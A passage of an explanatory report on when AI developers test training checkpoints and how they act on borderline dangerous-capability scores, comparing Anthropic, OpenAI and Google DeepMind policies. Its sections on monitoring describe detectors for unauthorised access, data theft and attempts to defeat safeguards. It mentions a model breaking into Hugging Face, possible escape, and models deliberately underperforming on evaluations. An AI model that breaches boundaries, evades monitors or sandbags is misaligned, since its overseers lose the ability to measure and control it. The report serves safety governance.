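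The explanation is less certain than the effect. If frequent results work by making losses more vivid, people who see them should worry more and think losses are more likely. Schwaiger and colleagues surveyed 982 of the students and found this pattern clearly in only one of the six versions. In the version with 30 rounds and money carried over, the students who saw results less often thought losses were more likely and larger, yet still invested more. The behavior the theory predicts could also come from an ordinary dislike of risk, without any special sensitivity to losses, if people judge each bet in isolation.

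### Which choice feels like the risky one

Economists ran these experiments on students, traders and other investors, not on AI developers. Sutter (2007) found that teams show the effect too, which may be the closest match to a developer's decision, since a group of leaders usually decides whether to escalate.

The investment results apply most directly if leaders see continued training as the gamble. Suppose the model's true success rate stays at 47%, so each look has a 22% chance of raising an alarm by scoring 50% or more. Suppose also that the company gains 1 unit from a quiet interval and loses 2 units to delay and investigation in an interval with an alarm. Continuing then gains 0.34 units per interval on average. If leaders count losses double and judge each interval separately, they value it at 0.78 − 0.22 × 4, or −0.10, and stop. If they judge three intervals together, they value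 the three at about +0.62 in total and continue. Frequent results would then produce too many pauses by leading them to judge each interval separately.

But leaders may see the pause as the loss, because they have a launch date, investors and a rival a few months behind. Loss aversion then favours continuing. In the earlier example, a missed crossing was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should have escalated whenever the probability of a crossing was above 4.8%. The next table shows how that cutoff changes for leaders who count losses double.

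| How leaders see the two costs | Cutoff for escalating |
|---|---|
| Both are losses | 4.8% |
| Harm from a crossing is a loss, and delay is only a missed gain | 2.4% |
| Delay is a loss, and harm to other people counts at face value | 9.1% |

Loss aversion doesn't change the decision when leaders feel both downsides as losses, because it doubles the weight of each. It matters only when they feel one more directly than the other. The last row is the worrying one for a company because much of the harm would fall on others.

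Deciding often can also encourage delay in people who are not loss averse. Suppose a security upgrade costs 20 units once and would prevent 5 units of expected harm in every remaining interval. At each decision, waiting until the next one seems better because it risks 5 units of harm and avoids spending 20. With six intervals left, waiting through all of them risks 30 units, so the developer should buy the upgrade now, but leaders who compare its cost only with the harm expected in the next interval will never buy it.

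The investment studies therefore can't show which way a particular developer will err, but the developer can look for signs of its own bias. If its leaders describe a pause as "losing six weeks" and a crossing as "a possible finding", they probably have the bias in the last row of the table.

### Known odds and favourable bets

In the standard experiment, every round offered a good bet and participants knew the odds, so caution clearly cost them money. A developer near a threshold can't be sure that continuing is a good bet. Once the model has crossed the threshold, continuing without safeguards may be a bad one, so a leader who has grown more cautious from seeing frequent results may be making the right choice, even though the reason for it is poor.

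Past results also gave the students no information about the next round, so someone who reduced their stake after three losses was reacting to chance. Scores from a training run are noisy too, but they also show whether the model is improving, and ignoring them would discard the evidence needed to detect a change. The currency traders' position was closer to that of someone reading these scores, since they had to learn from prices how the fund behaved, but the fund still rose on average.

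Unknown odds may push people towards caution, but as with loss aversion, the effect on a decision depends on which option feels uncertain. *Portfolio Choice and Risk Attitudes* (Charness and Gneezy, 2010) found evidence of both myopic loss aversion and ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unclear. A leader who dislikes ambiguity might pause at checkpoint 3 because nobody can say what 51% means. The same leader might instead find the threat too vague to justify a pause whose downsides are clear.

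The possible losses also differ. A student could lose only the amount they bet, and the median payment in the experiment by Schwaiger and colleagues was €2.49. A dangerous model would usually not be stolen, but a theft could cause far more harm than the developer gained from the extra weeks of training.

### When the worst rarely happens

People treat a small risk differently when they read about it and when they learn about it from experience. In prospect theory, the account of choice that Benartzi and Thaler used, people overweight small probabilities. Its standard formula for losses is

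*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69/(*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Under this formula, people weigh a stated 5% chance of disaster about as heavily as they should weigh an 11% chance. A leader who reads "5%" in a report may therefore be more cautious than the cost-ratio rule requires.

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron et al., 2004) found the opposite when people had to learn the odds for themselves. Half the participants read a description of two gambles. The others clicked two buttons to sample the outcomes as often as they liked, then made one choice that counted. In one problem, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

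Small samples explain part of the difference. Participants typically tried the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven to eight times each. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the big loss.

Developers learn from small samples too. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold and each further interval of training without safeguards carries a 1% chance of a serious theft. The developer would see no theft in ten intervals about 90% of the time. Staff would then remember that the model crossed the threshold without any harm. They might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the threshold was too low, and each run without a theft would make them more likely to dismiss the next warning.

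Looking at results more often does not correct this, because leaders still see only the scores and not the harm. A developer can partly compensate by putting the estimated probability and size of the harm next to every score, so that leaders decide from a description of the risk as well as from memory. It can also include thefts and accidents at other companies, which gives leaders a larger sample than their own history.

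### When alarms are usually false

Repeated false alarms can also make people complacent. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used video to time nurses' responses to patient monitor alarms in a children's hospital. Nurses took longer to respond when they had recently heard more alarms that needed no action.

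False alarms do not always have this effect. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed people on the coast of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in the same summer. The evacuation orders for the first storm turned out to be a false alarm for many residents, but this had little influence on whether they left for the second. Evacuation orders are rare and come with a public explanation, whereas a nurse may hear a monitor alarm many times an hour. A developer's alarms could resemble either, depending on how often they sound and whether anyone explains the false ones.

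A simple calculation shows how much fatigue could matter. Suppose nine in ten looks are at checkpoints with a true success rate of 45% and the rest are at checkpoints with a rate of 55%, and that leaders come to act on alarms only as often as past alarms have been right.

| Alarm at a score of | Alarm sounds for a model at 55% | Share of alarms that are real | Leaders act on a model at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
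| 45% or more | Over 99% | 17% | 17% |
| 50% or more | 93% | 54% | 50% |
| 54.5% or more | 58% | 94% | 55% |

The most sensitive alarm detects nearly every real crossing but leads to action on fewer of them than any other alarm. Real leaders would not follow this pattern exactly, and a single memorable false alarm might matter more than the average. Still, the pattern is a reason not to send every early warning to the people who can pause a run. In the two-stage rule, a score of 45% is useful because it only starts a larger test. Evaluators expect most of those tests to find nothing, so false alarms are part of their routine work.

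### Grouping results

If frequent results disturb leaders, the developer could show them the results less often. Similarly, according to Larson and colleagues, Israel's largest mutual fund manager, Bank Hapoalim, switched from monthly to quarterly performance reports so that occasional falls in price would not scare investors.

The simplest approach for a developer is to report one average for every three checkpoints, which prevents many false alarms. If a model's true rate stays at 47%, there is an 89% chance that at least one of nine checkpoint scores will reach 50%. The chance that at least one of the three averages will reach 50% is only 21%, provided the errors are independent.

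An average can also fail to show that the rate has crossed the threshold, because it responds slowly to a sudden jump. If the true rate is 45% at two checkpoints and 60% at the third, the average of the three scores will be below 50% about half the time. On the running scores, leaders would first see an average above the threshold at checkpoint 9.

Missing bad news for a quarter is usually safe for an investor with a diversified fund, but not for a developer whose model might escape or be stolen by a spy in the meantime.

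The investment experiments suggest a better way to group results. In the experiment by Schwaiger and colleagues, students who got results less often still saw the outcome of every round, but they saw three at a time and made one decision about the next three. They became less cautious even though the outcomes weren't averaged. A developer can likewise show leaders all three scores in one report, with the trend and the margin of error. Leaders would then see 45%, 45% and 60% and notice the jump.

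Another possible remedy is to make leaders think about the whole run before they see any single result. Klos (2013) found that myopic loss aversion weakened considerably when participants first had to estimate their total return over all the bets. Before training starts, a developer could have its leaders estimate how many of the ten scores would reach 50% if the model's true rate stayed at 47%. About two would, and leaders who have worked that out should find a score of 51% less surprising. They could do the same exercise for a model at 53%, where about two of the ten scores would fall below 50% and be falsely reassuring.

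### Testing often and deciding less often

Evaluators can test every checkpoint and compare the results with boundaries fixed in advance, while leaders meet less often. If the results set off an alarm, the leaders meet immediately. Precautions with a low trigger, such as restricting staff access, start without a meeting.

Suppose leaders in the running example meet after every third checkpoint. The evaluators call an earlier meeting if the cumulative sum from the section on change detection reaches its alarm threshold of 10 points, or if any single score is 59.5% or more. At checkpoint 3, leaders see scores of 43%, 47% and 51%, and the cumulative sum is 3.5 points. At checkpoint 6, they see 46%, 49% and 52%, and the sum is 8. The sum reaches 14 at checkpoint 8, so they meet then rather than at checkpoint 9. They have met three times, and nobody proposed removing safeguards in response to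 the fall to 46% at checkpoint 4.

This arrangement also keeps alarms credible. If each run has ten looks and the model stays at 45%, the cumulative sum interrupts the leaders with a false alarm about once every 28 runs, while the plain crossing rule does so about once per run. Lowering the alarm level to 6 points for dangers that can arise during training would raise the false alarm rate to about one in five runs.

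Leaders could undo the benefit by watching the scores between meetings. In the experiment by Larson and colleagues, both groups of currency traders could trade at any time, so seeing prices more often was enough to make one group hold less. A chief executive's live dashboard might therefore affect decisions even if the official schedule allowed only three. An evaluation team that already keeps the scores from the people training the model could also keep them from leaders between meetings.

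Keeping leaders away from the scores gives the evaluation team a lot of power and creates a new way to miss a crossing. The evaluators might hesitate to interrupt senior people, or a manager might ask them to wait for one more result. The developer can reduce this risk by having software send the alarm automatically and by giving a second group, such as outside evaluators, the same scores at the same time. Evaluators also need the right to call a meeting without an alarm, because a disturbing transcript or a sudden change in the model's behaviour may not affect the score.

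The investment studies make this arrangement plausible, but they did not test it on decisions about dangerous capabilities. A developer could do so cheaply with scores from old or simulated runs. One group of managers would see the scores one checkpoint at a time, and another would see them three at a time, with immediate alarms. The developer would then compare how often each group paused a safe model and how long each took to act on a dangerous one. An advantage of simulated runs is that the experimenters know when the model crossed the threshold.

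## What developers' policies require near a threshold

Evaluators and leaders can divide the work this way only if someone has already settled when to test, which results require action and who decides. The published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify some of this. They contain fewer numbers than in 2023, and their most definite rules now concern a model's behavior during training rather than its scores on capability tests.

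### Testing at fixed intervals

The early policies tied the timing of tests to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's first policy required them after every fourfold increase and every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included time limits because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable with little extra compute.

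The table applies the compute intervals to the running example under three assumptions: compute grows in proportion to the checkpoint number, the first look is at checkpoint 1, and the model gains 1.2 points per checkpoint. The last column gives the alert level needed at checkpoint 1 to cover measurement error and growth until the next look.

| Interval | Looks at checkpoints | Scores seen | Alert level at checkpoint 1 |
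|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 43%, 47%, 46%, 53% | 43% |
| Every fourfold increase | 1, 4 | 43%, 46% | 41% |
| Every sixfold increase | 1, 6 | 43%, 52% | 38% |

None of these schedules includes checkpoint 3, so nobody would have had to interpret the 51% score. Under the fourfold rule, the developer would see no score above 50% until its pre-release test. Longer intervals between tests can be safe only if the alert level is lower.

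*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* criticised Anthropic's interval between tests, which was longer than OpenAI's. It cited evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability might therefore change how dangerous a model is within a threefold increase, before Anthropic's next test was due. The paper called OpenAI's interval preferable, if the company could keep to it.

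Anthropic had tried to cover the gap between tests with a safety margin. The tests were supposed to give warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. Since testing took place at every fourfold increase, effective compute could grow by another 50% before reaching the threshold while the evaluators worked.

In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It also reported that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods and had relied on rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

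Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 it extended the time limit from three months to six, explaining that the shorter limit had led to rushed, lower-quality work.

The longer interval is reasonable if the extra three months reduce measurement error by more than the model's ability grows. In the earlier example, weak prompts lowered the score by five points, about as much as the model gains over four checkpoints. But developers may not use the extra time to improve elicitation, and the model's ability grows either way.

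### Anthropic's move from tests to arguments

Anthropic's board had previously approved particular evaluations in advance. Under the October 2024 version, the company instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic said it made the change because predefined tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold required, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

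This meant that clearance had to be proven, as in a clearance test, but without a confidence level. Anthropic also changed one threshold, for a model's ability to survive and copy itself autonomously, so that reaching it triggered more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but no longer automatically required stronger ones. This change made the threshold the first stage of a two-stage rule.

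Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy (February 2026) separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, partly because of uncertainty about test results. Anthropic wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models helped people with biological work, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

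Anthropic's precautionary safeguards protected its own models, but it had only a weak case for asking others to act because it could not say that a threshold had definitely been crossed. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights as evidence that the strongest safeguards were far beyond what one company could achieve. The report judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

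Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, contains no test scores. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out the evidence on each danger, the safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

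The public release of a model significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed calls for an earlier analysis. So does a finding that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish.

These deadlines are for publication, so they do not determine when evaluators test a checkpoint. If the developer in the running example saved a checkpoint every ten days, the run would last about three months and could begin and end between two Risk Reports. Anthropic tests snapshots during training, but version 3.4 lets the company decide how many to test and when.

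The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

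### A threshold based on a trend

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes more numbers than the others. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or looks set to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If ordinary progress multiplied effective compute by 9 in a year, progress at twice that speed would multiply it by 81.

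Anthropic compares the new rate of progress both with the rate it would otherwise have expected and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Using several generations prevents one unusually good model from triggering a false alarm, but a real change takes longer to confirm.

The running example shows roughly how much longer. Suppose a model's gains double from 1.2 to 2.4 points per checkpoint. With five looks before the change and five after, the two fitted slopes would differ by about 0.8 standard errors, which is almost no evidence. With ten looks on each side, they would differ by about 2.2 standard errors. A developer who waited for that much evidence would act ten checkpoints after the change began. This may be why Anthropic's wording covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one, though an expectation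 is easier to dispute.

The July revision settled one such disagreement. Suppose AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress slow down, so the overall rate of progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. A critic could answer that the other sources might recover, and the tools would already be in use by then.

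### What critics can fairly ask for

The forum post on OpenAI's first framework called for companies to make safety, security and deployment depend on test results "in a prespecified way". Version 3.4 no longer meets that standard.

Anthropic's reply about outdated tests is a good argument against fixing a test for years, but a weaker one against fixing it for three months. Before a training run starts, a developer knows which tests it has and can write down which scores would lead it to retest, tighten security or stop. It can replace the tests before the next run. Anthropic could do this without changing version 3.4.

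Outside review is a partial substitute. Version 3.4 requires it when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public report omits important information. The trust can also request a review at other times. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can challenge a poor argument, but training could pass another three checkpoints in that time. A separate annual review checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

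### Scores and judgement at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, still uses cutoffs for automated tests. These "indicative thresholds" are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Evaluators send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders who advise the company's management. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

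If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model without further work. If the scores exceed them, the group must still judge the quality of the tests and consider other evidence. Exceeding the cutoff therefore leads to further review, much like the 45% score in the two-stage rule, but OpenAI does not specify the size of the second test or the result that would decide the matter.

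OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real threshold crossings that set off an alarm. In the earlier calculation of alarm fatigue, an alarm at 50% had high recall but poor precision, and an alarm at 54.5% had the reverse. With 800 attempts instead of 200, an alarm at 50% would have a precision of about 98% and a recall above 99%. So both are achievable if the tests are large enough and few models are close to the threshold, but OpenAI's framework sets no target for either.

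OpenAI's framework requires an evaluation before the release of any model that could plausibly reach a threshold for which safeguards are not already in place. If its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, OpenAI also evaluates "an appropriate checkpoint" during training. A developer with poor forecasts could fail to see the need for this earlier evaluation. A model made by compressing or fine-tuning one that was below the High threshold normally inherits its clearance and needs no new safeguards, unless there is reason to think that its abilities have grown significantly.

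OpenAI allows for error in one direction by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, evaluators must either overcome the underperformance or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. The company also starts preparing safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

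The required response to crossing a threshold is clear only at the highest level. For Critical capabilities, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes that specification itself, so it also controls how long the halt lasts. The clause became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had concluded that the framework, which dated mostly from 2023, no longer fitted its models, and in July it had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for it. OpenAI said outside organisations would take part in the revision.

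### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Google DeepMind's framework has a direct equivalent of the alert level. The company runs "early warning" tests, and a score at the alert threshold means that the model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. This definition already accounts for capability growth between rounds. But the 2025 version replaced the sixfold and three-month intervals with testing "regularly", and outsiders cannot check whether an alert threshold is low enough without knowing the interval.

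Reaching an alert threshold leads to a response plan rather than a fixed response. The framework text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on LessWrong, requires suitable corporate bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council, to approve the plan.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, weak elicitation, the track record of similar assessments, and safeguards that fail or that people get around. This is broader than the margin calculated earlier, which covered only growth and random error. The Code does not give a formula or a minimum size for the margin.

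The Code also requires lighter tests at "trigger points" between full assessments. A company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model, among other things. For example, it could test every month, at every doubling of compute, or at the start of reinforcement learning.

In applying these requirements, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists trigger points that may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. Neither falls at a regular point during training, and the second depends on someone noticing the change by other means. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its published safety report. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or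 if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

The framework covers harms that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The lower figures do not bring lower capability thresholds, because the framework's upper two tiers for cyber and biological capabilities use almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds.

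In discussing safety margins, OpenAI says it has in some cases treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. This works like a clearance test, and how cautious it is depends on what counts as ruling out a crossing. In the running example, the 95% clearance test leads to escalation at checkpoint 2. At 70% confidence, the developer could clear checkpoints 1, 2 and 4, and would escalate at checkpoint 3. OpenAI does not state a confidence level or say that it will always follow this practice.

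### Alarms about behaviour

OpenAI's rules for training in progress are much more specific. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. This monitoring covers unauthorised access, data theft, destructive acts and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting such activity.

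If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take their full time, the activity could continue for up to an hour after detection.

This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue and sets a deadline, which no published rule for capability scores does. It also implies that a missed breach is much worse than a needless pause. If "conclusively" means 95% sure that the alarm is false, the teams should pause whenever the probability of a real breach is above 5%, which treats a missed breach as 19 times as bad as a needless pause. At 99%, it would be 99 times as bad. Such ratios are plausible because pausing one activity is brief and easy to reverse, while an escape may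 not be.

In September 2026 OpenAI added guidelines for whole training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still developing a framework to formalize the practices.

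The Chinese business journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently estimates the risk in a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert by its deadline. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run at once.

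Letting any one reviewer veto a run makes missed dangers less likely and false alarms more likely. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a safe run and a 70% chance of stopping a dangerous one. At least one would stop a safe run 27% of the time and a dangerous run 97% of the time. A majority vote would stop a safe run about 3% of the time and a dangerous run about 78% of the time. Real reviewers read the same documents and talk to one another, so the difference would be smaller. They may also hesitate to use a veto that everyone will trace to them.

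The automatic pause avoids that hesitation because nobody has to choose to stop. However, it triggers only when nobody acknowledges the alert in time, so a team that acknowledges the alert and then misjudges it can keep training unless the 30-minute rule or a veto stops it.

OpenAI has since made pausing faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage, from research through internal use to release. Research models train without internet access, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026) that a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. A research job stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which can be far less time than the decision to halt takes.

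The scores at checkpoints 3 and 4 would not trigger any of these alarms, because a model that improves from 46% to 52% on a cyber test has not broken any boundary. A less capable model that tries to break out of its test environment should trigger an alarm whatever its score. Behaviour alarms cannot replace capability tests, because they respond only after a model has started to do something wrong. By then, a very capable model might succeed within minutes or avoid detection.

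Capability judgements also determine where monitoring runs. OpenAI requires it for training and tests with tools when a model is at least as capable as its Sol model. The company extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools only after deciding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model. If a developer misses a threshold crossing, the monitoring meant to limit the damage may therefore not be running.

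### The rules side by side

| Policy | When a look is due | What calls for action | Who decides | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No schedule for checkpoints; Risk Report every 3–6 months | A judgement that the risk is too high | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Explain the reasoning in the Risk Report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Before release; during training if forecasts suggest danger | Scores above indicative thresholds, plus other evidence | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Deep dive |
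| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Before release; lighter tests at trigger points | A new risk tier, after a safety margin | As in the Preparedness Framework | May treat the threshold as crossed |
| OpenAI, training alerts | Continuous monitoring | A likely breach of a critical security boundary | Safety, security and research teams | Pause after 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Before starting or continuing a frontier run | A veto, an unacknowledged alert or a failed safety case | Any one senior reviewer | Dissenting report and reply |
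| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Regularly | A score at an alert threshold | Company safety councils | Alert threshold set below the critical level |
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessments, with lighter tests at trigger points | Risk not acceptable after a safety margin | The company | Wider safety margin |

None of these policies sets a permitted error rate for capability results, limits the number of evaluations or retests, or specifies how to combine a high score with a later low one. METR's comparison of three early policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that they planned evaluations before release, during training and after release. This finding doesn't establish how many evaluations would take place during training.

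The gap matters most when results conflict. If OpenAI had set an indicative threshold of 50%, its advisers would have to weigh the evidence after the 51% score at checkpoint 3, and they could order a deep dive. After the 46% score at checkpoint 4, they could clear the new checkpoint. The framework does not require them to take the earlier doubt into account or to finish the deep dive first. Anthropic would consider the same two scores as part of a wider argument, whose strength would depend on who wrote it and who had time to challenge it.

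The policies are also vague about removing safeguards. Anthropic commits to either keeping the practices described in a Risk Report or reporting noteworthy changes, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. If it had a clear lead with a highly capable model, it would delay development until it could make a strong case for safety, but it could also end the delay if it lost that lead.

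OpenAI can reduce its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Both companies' written grounds for relaxing requirements depend more on competitors than on new evidence about the model. Neither policy specifies how many low scores, or how large a test, would show that an alarm was false.

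## How developers have acted on ambiguous results

Developers have had no fixed rule for borderline or conflicting scores, so they have decided such cases one at a time. Several have added safeguards before deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. Later evidence supported this precaution for OpenAI's Astra, counted against it for a Google DeepMind model, and did not settle whether it was needed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

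### A threshold or a warning line

In 2024, a critic comparing companies' dangerous-capability tests accused Anthropic of treating its threshold for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as only a warning line. The critic read Anthropic's policy as requiring stronger safeguards for a model that reached the threshold, but Anthropic had implied that it might not add them. The critic accepted that Anthropic had not broken its policy, because no model had reached the threshold. The critic also thought the threshold might be too low, but wanted Anthropic to raise it officially instead of reinterpreting it.

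On October 15 the critic withdrew the accusation after concluding that the policy was ambiguous and did not contain that commitment. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity that month by revising the policy to make the threshold a trigger for more testing.

At checkpoint 3, a developer that treats 50% as a warning line would respond to the 51% score with more tests, while one that treats it as a limit would add safeguards at once. If the policy allows both readings, outsiders can't tell afterwards whether the developer followed it.

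### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights by sophisticated criminals. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but expected that a model might soon need ASL-3, and it began preparing the safeguards before any model required them.

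When Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The model's test results had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that provided some of the evidence. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attack. One group used only the internet, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Experts gave much higher grades to the plans written with Claude, especially with Opus 4, and found fewer critical failures in them.

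Anthropic published this account in September 2025 but had already reported trials of this kind in the model's system card in May. These trials therefore explain the decision better than they test it.

The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that check requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives the company a chance to notice. Anthropic described the extra computing needed for the classifiers as moderate and acknowledged that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

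Later evidence did not settle whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Carrying out a plan in a laboratory is different from writing one, and a 2024 pilot study of basic laboratory work had found no sign that an earlier Claude model helped. But the pilot had only eight participants, and even those without Claude did surprisingly well. The longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous. Anthropic had said it might remove the protections if it found Opus 4 was below the threshold, but none of this evidence showed that it was.

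This kind of false alarm costs less when progress is rapid. If the next model will need the safeguards, a developer that adds them too early pays to run them for a few extra months, but it would have had to build them anyway. Anthropic gave a similar reason for acting early, saying that it could test and refine the protections before it depended on them.

At the same release, Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not publicly done so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels to describe increasingly strict safeguards.

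That reply answers part of the objection. A company can judge that a model doesn't need the next set of safeguards even if it hasn't designed them yet, as long as it has defined the capability that would require them. But if that judgement is wrong, the company won't have those safeguards ready.

In 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for automating research, but treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as past its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons without being certain that it was. These judgements concern different evidence, so they don't conflict. Anthropic had used safeguards against weapons misuse since Opus 4, which made it relatively easy to treat Mythos 5.1 as past the weapons threshold. Where adequate safeguards don't exist yet, a company has a stronger motive to decide that the evidence rules out the danger.

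### Alerts at Google DeepMind

In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The company sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical levels, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but that later models might reach it in the foreseeable future. It released the model and planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

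The company repeated some of the cyber tests on an updated version in May, and tested a new model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in August. The table shows how many practice challenges each model solved. The August results come from a benchmark with a different name but the same number of tasks at each difficulty level.

| Model | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 6 | 11 | 4 |
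| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | 6 | 17 | 4 |

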